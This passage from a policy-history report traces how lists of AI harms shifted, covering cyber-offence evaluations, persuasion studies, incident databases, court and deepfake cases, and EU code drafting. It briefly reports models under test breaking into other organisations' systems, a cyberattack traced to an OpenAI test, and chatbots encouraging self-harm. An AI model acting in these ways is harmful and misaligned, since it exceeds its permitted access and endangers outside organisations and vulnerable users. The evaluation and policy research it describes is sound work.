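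General-purpose models took longer. The British government has tested their hacking skills since 2023, and in 2024 the best could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to the AI Security Institute. Many of its tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

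The institute also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. In later tests by the AI Security Institute, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and also completed a second network, on which every earlier model had failed.

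These networks were easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending them and setting off alarms had no consequences for the model. Some critics also suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating to promote its product. Epoch AI checked the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found the company about half right.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Most of these tests measured exploiting known flaws, and the evidence on finding new ones was less clear. In May 2026, reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl,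 a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Because of the jump, Anthropic chose not to sell the model to everyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software first. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that this model routed certain questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a less capable one. A small group of defenders got Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

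Three days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw both models. Officials then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The limits ended in July. A White House official denied having approved the wider release and told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted".

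Restricted access has outlasted these disputes. In November 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it had vetted, and offered the public the same underlying model with safeguards, as Fable 5.2.

Cyberattack had been on American lists for ten years, and central to them under Obama, Biden and Trump, before AI capabilities jumped in 2026. The jump changed how companies and officials responded to that risk. Listing a harm takes little effort, whereas holding back a product loses sales and annoys customers, so it makes sense that people wanted more evidence before holding one back.

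Officials' ranking of the two harms also has little to do with the evidence. In October 2023, Sunak put chemical and biological weapons first and cyberattacks third. Researchers have since produced much firmer evidence about hacking, which they can test on a simulated network without endangering anyone. Sunak's order is easier to explain by the number of people a pandemic could kill.

### Persuasion: steady evidence and unsteady lists

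By the time OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework in April 2025, several large experiments had shown that AI could change people's minds. Most asked people how much they agreed with a statement before and after reading AI-written text or talking to a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues collected a sample of these experiments, including the following five.

| Subject | Participants | Form | Effect of AI, in percentage points | Effect of people |
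|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political propaganda | 8,221 | Text | 21.2 | 23 |
| Policy issues | 25,982 | Text | 9 | 8 |
| Policy issues | 76,977 | Mostly conversation | 12 | Not measured |
| Trivia questions | 1,242 | Conversation | 17 | 9 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | 2,190 | Conversation | 16.5 (a reduction) | Not measured |

The human-written texts in the propaganda study came from real covert campaigns, so the AI was nearly as persuasive as professionals. The effect on belief in conspiracy theories lasted at least two months, and it shows that AI's ability to persuade can also be useful. People in the trivia study had money at stake, though they probably cared less about the answers than about their politics.

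Persuasiveness also grew with model size, but slowly. One study estimated that training with ten times the computing power added about 1.8 percentage points. Tailoring a message to its reader added about three points in some studies and little or nothing in others. Persuasiveness did not jump suddenly, as hacking ability did, in a way that might have prompted every company to revise its list at once.

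Evidence from outside the laboratory is much weaker. AI companies have investigated influence campaigns that used their models and found little sign that people shared the content widely. Only about 1% of social media content flagged as misleading was classed as AI-generated. A propagandist still has to get people to read the message, which often costs more than writing it, and readers may also hear the other side. AI does seem to help in some ordinary disputes. One study estimated that complaints written with AI were nine percentage points more likely to win compensation.

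These results would probably put models at the medium level on OpenAI's 2023 scale, far short of being able to change the views of a whole country. OpenAI could therefore argue that the evidence did not justify treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk. But the evidence changed too gradually to explain why OpenAI removed the category or why Google DeepMind then added manipulation. Of the six harms, persuasion is the clearest case of lists changing for reasons other than capability.

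### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT changed what the public saw of AI more than what models could do. OpenAI had released GPT-3, the model in the propaganda experiment above, in 2020, so AI could already write effective propaganda two years before most people had used a chatbot. ChatGPT ran on a successor that was better at following instructions, and anyone could try it on a free website.

Visibility and capability therefore need separate tests. Researchers can measure capability by giving the same task to successive models, and visibility by counting users, news articles and mentions in parliament. If visibility affected the lists, harms that GPT-3 could already cause should have appeared on them only after November 2022. If capability mattered more, those harms should have appeared in 2020 or 2021, and later additions should match improvements in the models.

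Confabulation, in which a model confidently states falsehoods, supports the visibility explanation. GPT-3 confabulated in 2020, but NIST gave the problem its own entry only in 2024, after millions of people had seen a chatbot invent something. The World Economic Forum likewise gave AI a separate item in its survey only after ChatGPT's release. Visibility explains the inclusion of biological weapons less well, since ordinary users would have seen nothing in ChatGPT to suggest pathogens. The more capable GPT-4, whose developers had tested it for dangerous uses, came out in March 2023 and is a likelier influence on what officials wrote that year.

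Mythos Preview was almost the reverse of ChatGPT, because it was a large advance in at least one dangerous skill but hardly anyone could use it. Within two months, the American government still moved towards checking models before release. Officials evidently did not need millions of voters to try a model before they acted. However, press coverage and Anthropic's own warnings made the model famous, so this case cannot show the effect of capability without publicity.

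### When an early list is a success

A list is not much use as a warning if it names a danger only after somebody has caused it. On this view, the long gaps in the table are evidence of good judgement. Biological weapons are the best example. Officials and companies named the harm about two years before the trials showed a clear effect, which gave them time to design tests and safeguards. Anthropic began preparing its stronger protections before Claude Opus 4 was ready, and developing them in the week of the release would have been much harder.

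Early warnings also have drawbacks. Governments that act too soon may get stuck with measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". And if safeguards prevent every attack, the warning can look like a false alarm. It is therefore fairer to judge an early list by whether AI systems became able to cause the harm than by whether the harm occurred.

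This defence can excuse almost any entry, though, unless the forecast was specific enough to be proved wrong. The White House's 2016 report on automation estimated the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two, so readers can begin checking those estimates now. Russell and colleagues argued only that superintelligence was more than negligibly likely. That may have been a good reason to fund research, but nothing in the following ten years could have disproved it.

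### Why the dates cannot show a cause

Whether a harm was listed before or after AI systems became capable of it can depend on how that capability is dated. Cyberattack was listed after the capability appeared if the 2016 contest counts, but more than eight years before it if only general-purpose models count. Biological weapons were listed two years before the capability if a better written plan is enough. If the test is a novice succeeding in a laboratory, the list is still ahead of the capability.

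Lists can also affect when researchers find an ability. An ability may seem to arrive soon after a list names it because researchers started looking for it then. Britain created its testing team in the same year that its officials made dangerous capabilities the focus of their list, and that team later measured the jump in AI systems' hacking ability. Governments and companies spent far less on measuring many other harms. An ability can also exist long before it is measured, as GPT-3's ability to write propaganda did for years.

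Even when a political change soon follows a new AI ability, it may also have other causes. In September 2026, American senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites sources who said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction. Congress was also alarmed by a July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face that began with an OpenAI test, and OpenAI was lobbying for national safety rules in the same week. More capable models were probably a cause of all three. The bill's timing therefore does little to show whether the senators were responding to the models, the attack, the resignation or the lobbying.

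## Did the lists follow incidents?

Well-known incidents rarely put a new harm on a list. Six famous cases between 2016 and 2025 ranged from biased risk scores in American courts to the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. In all six, somebody had listed the harm before the public heard of the case. Incidents affected laws more than lists, and officials responded fastest when they already had a proposal.

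### What American officials cited

The most direct test is Schiff's study of 63 federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and coded more than 4,100 paragraphs for the problems, solutions and events in them. Schiff classes protests, scandals and disasters as social and ethical events, and all other events as "traditional", including technical advances, a computer's victory at a game, military moves by rival countries and expert warnings.

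Only 10 of the 63 documents mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster, while 40 mentioned a traditional event. Traditional events made up nearly 96% of all events mentioned. By 2020 the press had covered biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software and self-driving car crashes, but officials cited very few of these. They also hardly mentioned the public warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

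Yet 41 of the documents mentioned fairness or bias. At least 31 of those must have cited no scandals, so officials did not need an incident to list the harm.

Officials can react to a scandal without citing it, and Schiff suggests that incidents may have influenced legislators or public opinion instead. The sample comes mostly from executive agencies and includes budget documents, whose writers have little reason to discuss a wrongful arrest. Schiff was also the only coder. But the study defined a focusing event more loosely than Birkland did, and a stricter definition would have produced an even lower count.

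### What the incident databases record

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors review it. The database held 962 incidents in March 2025 (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*) and about 1,200 by October.

Researchers at MIT use a language model to sort these incidents by type of risk. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reports several trends:

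- Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation have made up a growing share of incidents each year since 2022, and so has false or misleading information.
- The share that resulted from weak or unreliable performance has fallen each year since 2021.
- Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents.
- People cause a growing share of incidents on purpose.

Official lists did not follow these trends closely. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework in April 2025, and three months later the White House recommended that NIST delete references to misinformation. Both subjects were growing in the database at the time. Officials had added biological weapons to their lists in 2023, when nobody was known to have used AI in a biological attack.

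The database is a poor measure of harm, though, because a rising count doesn't show what caused the rise. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI may have become more harmful per use, more people may be using it, or people may be reporting more of what goes wrong.

Self-driving cars allow a rare check because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded between 1 and 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month and had none in 54% of months. The two monthly counts barely moved together (a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).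 Allowing for late reporting made little difference.

Before an event becomes an entry, somebody has to notice the harm and connect it to AI, which is easier with a car crash than with a rejected job application. A journalist then has to find it interesting, and almost all the reports in the database are in English. Finally, somebody has to submit the story. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people, mostly current or former editors, had each submitted hundreds of reports. The editors' interests may partly explain why as many as seven incidents concern ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire.

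The events a collection records also depend on how it defines an incident, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, and AIAAIC, a similar collection, also accepts events that could have caused harm. Recent laws define incidents more narrowly. California's frontier AI law requires reports of catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so a wrongful arrest would belong in the database but not in a report to the state.

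Public attention can also add entries to the lists. *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (2024) argues that a technical fault becomes an incident only if it also troubles people and institutions. The database's record of chatbots and self-harm is an example. Mengesha and colleagues searched for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six were about individual people, three reported safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful answers, and three were broader accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Because of the broader accounts, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Publicity about earlier deaths probably prompted some of the tests and statements.

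Journalists may then report the entries as a measure of danger. Cuthbertson (2025) wrote in *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* that dangerous incidents had reached record levels in 2024. In 2026 the database's staff wrote in an informal blog post that deepfake fraud had become a default business model. Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, *The Guardian* called the post a "study" in a headline.

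### Risk scores in American courts

COMPAS is a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. On 23 May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of it, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). The reporters compared defendants' scores with what they did over the next two years, which is the period COMPAS uses, according to the American privacy group EPIC. They found that the program was much more likely to wrongly label black defendants than white defendants as future criminals. The article also named and pictured individual defendants, including Bernard Parker, who is black and was rated high risk, and Dylan Fugett, who is white and was rated low risk.

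The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. Both findings can be true if the two groups have different rates of rearrest.

In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council cited ProPublica's article in its report on AI, noting that speakers at its workshops had often used the example. But the White House had published its own report on discrimination and big data, which covered criminal justice, 19 days before the article came out. The article therefore gave the council a vivid example of a harm that was already on the government's agenda.

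The case may have had a larger effect in Europe. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act put software that assesses criminal risk in its high-risk tier. Lupo (2023) thinks, in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, that the publicity about COMPAS may have been one reason, but has no direct evidence. Lupo's figures suggest the Commission wasn't simply counting incidents. In the AIAAIC collection, only 11 incidents came from the justice sector, about 6% of those involving government, while the police accounted for about 40%.

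### Two events of March 2018

The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke on 17 March 2018. The political consultancy had obtained the Facebook data of tens of millions of people, most without their consent, to target voters. The next day, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car.

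The California Legislature's *CA AB375* (2018), the state's consumer privacy act, names the first of these events, Cambridge Analytica, in one of the findings at its start. The finding says that people's desire for privacy controls "is heightened" as a result, as reproduced in Perkins Coie's *CCPA Text as Amended*. Bob Hertzberg, a state senator who helped write the bill, said that it included "issues related to Cambridge Analytica", according to IVN's *California Wave*.

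The legislature passed the bill on 28 June, just over three months after the scandal, with no votes against it. It could act that quickly because campaigners had filed a proposal for a public vote on data privacy in 2017, before the scandal. IVN's *California Legislature Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country* (2018) reports that 625,000 people signed the proposal, almost twice the number required. Technology companies were reportedly ready to spend $100 million to defeat it, and both sides avoided that campaign when the legislature passed a somewhat weaker bill.

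Privacy was on the AI lists before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence made data protection a priority in *AI in the UK* (2018), which came out in April but went to the printers four days before the story broke. Targeted propaganda had also been on a prominent list since February, when Brundage and colleagues published their report on malicious uses of AI.

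The Cambridge Analytica scandal may have helped to make manipulation a separate concern. In February 2019, ministers from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes*. They feared that "micro-targeting", tailoring messages to individuals or small groups, could leave people unable to form opinions independently. Cambridge Analytica had advertised this service, though there is little evidence that it changed many votes.

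After Herzberg's death, Uber immediately suspended its self-driving tests and several states opened investigations, according to Abraham and colleagues. The number of self-driving car incidents in the database rose sharply, then returned to its usual level within a year.

The crash's effect on general AI lists is hard to find. The White House council had already covered accidents in 2016 and proposed collecting data on crashes and near misses involving self-driving cars. The OECD principles of May 2019 include safety but don't mention any crash. Lupo notes that the high-risk list in the 2021 AI Act proposal left out self-driving cars, even though they were involved in almost 9% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. The EU has separate laws on vehicle safety, so the omission doesn't mean that it ignored them. Regulators who already dealt with cars could respond to the crash without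 anyone rewriting a list of AI harms.

### The deepfakes of early 2024

Three deepfake cases made headlines within a few weeks at the start of 2024. A robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on social media. An employee in Hong Kong sent $25.6 million to fraudsters after a video call with what appeared to be colleagues.

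The phone call brought the fastest response. On 8 February, less than three weeks after the call, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial" voice covered AI-generated voices. The commission had begun asking for comments on AI and phone calls the previous November, and it did not have to wait for Congress because it was interpreting an existing law.

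Congress was slower to act on sexual deepfakes. Within a week of the Swift images, senators introduced a bill to let victims sue, but the first major federal law on the subject, the Take It Down Act, came in May 2025. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request.

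Voice fraud and AI-made sexual images were on the lists before the incidents. Brundage and colleagues had warned about fake videos in 2018, and Biden's executive order of October 2023 had covered both harms. But earlier texts had mostly proposed labelling AI-made content, which does little to help the person depicted. After the incidents, American lawmakers concentrated on punishing offenders and removing the content.

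Teenage girls had been pressing for such laws before the Swift case. Richards and colleagues describe a campaign that followed reports of fake nude images of pupils circulating at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, in 2023. A 14-year-old, who said more than 30 girls were affected, met lawmakers in Washington with her mother. New Jersey promised a new law, and two members of Congress, one from each party, reintroduced an existing bill. The police never recovered the images, so the campaign relied on the girls' accounts.

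Richards and colleagues found some evidence that incidents were more likely to draw a public response when both the developer and the user of the AI system were unknown. Neither was known in 9.4% of all incidents, and most of those involved deepfakes. Yet such cases made up 29% of the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had recorded a public response. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded new laws because victims had nobody to hold responsible. The finding is tentative because the numbers are small and editors decided what to record as a response.

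### The deaths of young chatbot users

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI. In these and later cases, families alleged that chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to users' mental health problems, often over thousands of messages.

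New York passed a law on AI companions in May 2025, and California followed in October. California's law addresses what the families had described, though it does not name either boy. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. Companies must also remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

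NIST had listed encouragement of self-harm and emotional attachment to chatbots in its July 2024 profile, three months before Garcia's suit. They were details within broader entries in a technical guide. After the suits, these harms became the main subject of state laws.

Legislators acted before any court had decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths. This is hard to determine because a person who confides in a chatbot may already be in distress. Andrew Strait of the British AI Security Institute said at a 2026 conference that governments had needed whistleblowers and companies' internal studies before they had enough evidence to act on social media (Bracy, 2026, *AI risks are here*). Conversations with chatbots are even harder to study because they are usually private.

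### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A harm that has a large effect in one country can have much less effect abroad. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many to repay everything they had received. Some families lost their homes. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to select applications for checks, and the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

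Two months later, the Council of Europe's ministers adopted a declaration on AI in decisions about social services. They asked for human oversight, good data and protection against discrimination, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopts declaration*. In April the European Commission's AI Act proposal classified software that decides who may receive public benefits as high-risk. The scandal may have influenced both texts, but they set out general principles and categories, and such documents usually take many months to draft. Discrimination was also on official AI lists by 2016, before the scandal became public.

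The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had less influence outside Europe. In her 2023 London speech, Kamala Harris gave examples of people already harmed by AI, including a man who lost his health cover. She did not mention the Dutch parents, although thousands of them had suffered in much the same way. Most of the evidence was in Dutch. The software was also only one of several causes, along with a harsh law and officials who had ignored parents' complaints for years.

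Governments may also be reluctant to list harms they cause themselves. Lupo found that the government sector accounted for more than a fifth of the incidents in the AIAAIC collection, but only two of 108 ethics guidelines dealt with AI in public administration. Richards and colleagues found almost no recorded responses to incidents in which public bodies harmed people, even when the police arrested the wrong person. The one exception was in Detroit, where the police changed their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

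### When incidents made a difference

At the same conference, Simon MacDougall, a privacy executive, said that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". The six cases suggest that an identifiable victim, a clear link to AI, and an already drafted remedy might matter more than an event's size.

| Case | Identifiable victim | Clear link to AI | Remedy already drafted | Main effect |
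|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 2016 | Yes | Yes | No | Example in a US report; possibly an entry in an EU law |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Millions of users, but no single face | Partly | Yes | Named in a California law within four months |
| Uber crash, 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | Tests suspended; little sign of an effect on general lists |
| Deepfakes, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | US ruling on calls within three weeks; federal law on sexual images in 2025 |
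| Chatbot deaths, 2024–2025 | Yes | Disputed | No | Two state laws within a year of the first suit |
| Dutch benefits scandal, 2021 | Yes, in the Netherlands | One cause among several | No | Government resigned; weaker effect abroad |

The deepfakes had a named victim, an obvious link to AI and a remedy already drafted, and they brought the quickest official action. The drafted remedy seems to matter most for speed. California's legislators had one and acted on Cambridge Analytica within months, although the scandal had no single victim and was more about data than AI. The Uber crash had a named victim and an obvious link to AI, but the main bill on self-driving cars then before Congress was poorly suited as a response because it was meant to let companies put more of them on the road.

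Six famous cases cannot prove this pattern, partly because legislators introduce so many bills that a historian can often find an earlier one that seems to fit an incident. The pattern also describes laws more than lists. A list can include a harm without a remedy, and the lists usually included these harms before the incidents happened.

The first response to a serious incident can also be a demand for answers. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had entered other organisations' systems. Nineteen members of the House of Representatives signed a letter calling for immediate hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026).

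The chatbot deaths fit the pattern least well. The link to AI was disputed and no remedy was ready, yet two large states passed laws within a year. The most likely reason is the victims' age. Gill Whitehead, a policy fellow at Oxford who spoke at the same conference as MacDougall, said that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children" and expected further incidents to lead to more regulation.

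## Did the lists follow campaigners, experts and industry?

Organised advocates influenced some lists, mostly when a list's writers needed their expertise or signatures. The best-documented case is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its drafters made large-scale discrimination a compulsory subject in December 2024, then made it optional in March 2025, after several large AI companies had said they would not sign. Public opinion probably mattered less. Extinction reached government lists in 2023, yet in a 2025 test it moved Americans less than any other AI danger.

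### Three coalitions and their money

| Coalition | Main sources of money | What it argues | How it reaches governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms: academics, civil rights and digital rights groups | Charitable foundations, such as Ford and MacArthur | AI already hurts people, especially those with little power | Consultations, open letters, existing rights law |
| Extreme risk: safety researchers and campaigners | Open Philanthropy and a few rich technologists | AI could cause a catastrophe, so governments must prepare early | Expert appointments, research institutes, contacts in AI companies |
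| Industry: AI companies, investors and trade associations | Company revenue and investors | AI brings great benefits, which heavy regulation would delay | Hearings, private meetings, the choice to sign or refuse voluntary codes |

The first coalition had an early success in 2014, when a group of civil rights organisations informed the White House's review of big data. Foundations pay for much of its work. In 2021 the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations were among the funders who gave $3.7 million to launch the Distributed AI Research Institute. Its founder, Timnit Gebru, had left Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. On 1 November 2023, the day of Kamala Harris's speech in London, the White House announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI work in the public interest, though only part of that was for campaigning about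 harms.

Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the second coalition to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of general AI, but in 2005 its staff turned to the dangers. A small group of private donors supported the field until 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away much of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, started a programme on AI risk. By 2023 it had granted $330 million for this work, including courses, fellowships, academic research and new organisations. It quickly increased its grants for AI policy after ChatGPT's release.

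This coalition also had unusually close ties to the companies it worried about. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who was the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute and became DeepMind's first investor. Dario Amodei led safety work at OpenAI before leaving to start Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics in the field still argue that the grant helped OpenAI build dangerous systems sooner, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that Open Philanthropy gained some say over safety.

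According to Campos and Schiff, the 2023 extinction statement became major news in large part because company leaders signed it. They warn that friendships with these leaders may discourage funders from supporting anything too hostile to the industry. They consider AI ethics researchers a more natural ally for the coalition, but the two groups competed for attention and funding. Campos founded SaferAI, which works on extreme risks, so this is partly an insider's account, though a fairly critical one.

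AI companies pay for their own advocacy. Governments also depend on these companies, because the companies know their models best and because a voluntary code achieves little if they refuse to sign it.

The coalitions overlap, so the influence of each is hard to measure. Anthropic, for example, is an AI company whose founders came from the extreme-risk network. If Anthropic asks a government to list biological weapons as an AI harm, the request comes from both industry and that network.

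### The EU code, draft by draft

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, but leaves most of the details to a code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. The European Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to lead the drafting, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and campaign groups commented on the code. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Markus Anderljung, a researcher on frontier AI regulation, was a vice-chair of the group on governance. A separate group handled risk assessment.

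| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, CBRN weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main list | Main list | Optional | Part of a general duty |
| Privacy | Not on main list | Companies must consider it | Optional | Part of a general duty |
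| Child sexual abuse material | Not on main list | Companies must consider it | Optional | Part of a general duty |

The first draft named six systemic risks, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. Five are on the main list in the table, and the sixth was the use of models to automate AI research. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) made this part of loss of human oversight, so the list fell to five but still covered the same subjects.

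Companies that signed would have had to treat all five as systemic risks. The entry on discrimination covered cases where a model's own tendencies led to illegal discrimination against large numbers of people. For example, many employers might use one biased model for important decisions, or developers might build it into other products. It did not cover deliberate misuse of a model.

The drafters also published the considerations behind their choices. They looked for risks that were specific to the most capable models and had a significant impact. They gave more weight to a risk if the harm could spread quickly, set off further harms or be impossible to reverse, or if a few people could affect many. They also considered practical matters, such as whether the risk was recognised in major international texts, whether a model's developer could assess it, and whether anyone had already done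 so.

Discrimination fits the practical considerations well, since researchers had been measuring bias for years. It fits speed and irreversibility less well, and simple software can discriminate too. The drafters weighed all this in December and kept discrimination on the main list, so these considerations alone do not explain why they moved it in March.

The third draft's main list had four risks. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, an example policy based mainly on that draft, covers cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The drafters had moved discrimination and privacy to an optional list, and the Centre for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, complained about this in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The optional list also included child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

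### Who wanted discrimination back on the list

Sixteen organisations and individuals signed CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter of protest to the commissioner responsible. They feared that companies would now choose which risks to examine, and that outside assessors would check only those. The signatories included children's rights and free speech groups, as well as The Future Society and Pour Demain, which work on severe risks from advanced AI. At least some people in the extreme-risk field therefore wanted discrimination and abuse on the list too.

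Others made similar complaints. CAIDP, a digital policy group that took part in the drafting, said the draft moved further from protecting fundamental rights. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC asked for changes to the risk list. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, along with representatives of Spain's former Council presidency, sent the Commission a letter of concern.

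The protest letter answers three reasons that people had given for the change:

1. **Company practice.** The drafters wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of the frameworks cited made no serious attempt to cover human rights or child abuse material.
2. **The place where harm arises.** On this argument, bias appears in a finished product, such as hiring software, so the company selling that product should deal with it. The signatories replied that the way developers train a model can also make it biased, and that the Act gives them duties regardless of what other companies must do.
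3. **The legal definition.** On a narrow reading, a systemic risk must result from the special abilities of the most advanced models. The signatories replied that the Act's definition expressly mentions fundamental rights.

The third argument is the strongest, but the Act supports both sides. Its definition covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which fits a pathogen design tool better than a biased hiring program. However, the Act's explanatory passage on systemic risk mentions discrimination and privacy. The narrow reading also makes it harder to explain why manipulation stayed on the list, since less capable models can write propaganda too.

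Companies had considerable bargaining power. *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*, a commentary on the third draft by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that several large developers had said they would not sign the previous version. The protest letter's signatories believed the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code". But the industry was not united. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, criticised the choice of systemic risks and worried about the effect on smaller developers.

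Company influence is the most likely explanation for the decision. Between the second and third drafts, in February 2025, several large companies published frontier safety frameworks, which gave the drafters a ready model, and JD Vance attacked European regulation at the Paris summit. A change of drafters cannot explain the decision, because the same chairs and vice-chairs signed both drafts, and discrimination did not become less common in those three months. Company influence was not complete, however, since the drafters kept manipulation on the main list even though few company frameworks covered it.

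The campaigners won back part of what they had lost. The final code requires companies to identify possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They must give particular attention to the code's four named risks. A company can no longer treat fundamental rights as optional, but it has more freedom to decide that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk. OpenAI's 2026 compliance document, for example, has no risk tiers for discrimination.

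The changes did not satisfy every company. Meta refused to sign the final code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Witnesses in the Senate

For Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, access to lawmakers mattered because it let companies influence how senators understood the technology. Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. Industry representatives repeatedly made three claims, and Leach found senators making them too:

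- AI will bring enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer.
- Nobody can stop its development.
- American companies must lead so that AI reflects American values.

Leach argues that these beliefs made present harms seem worth accepting and strict regulation seem pointless or unpatriotic. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, said he did not expect a pause in AI development, although some experts wanted one. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress for "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI but not the technology itself. A list of harms based on that principle would include biased hiring software, but the company that built the underlying model would have few obligations.

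How dominant the industry was depends on how one counts. Leach states that ten of 16 participants represented the industry, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels only eight simply as technology industry. Another five had current or former industry roles as well as academic or other work, including Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher formerly at Google. The other eight were mostly academics and representatives of the news media.

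The hearings also do not show that senators learned these ideas from companies. Leach quotes William Dally of the chip designer Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Both were probably repeating a common belief. A better test would compare what senators said before and after they heard from company witnesses.

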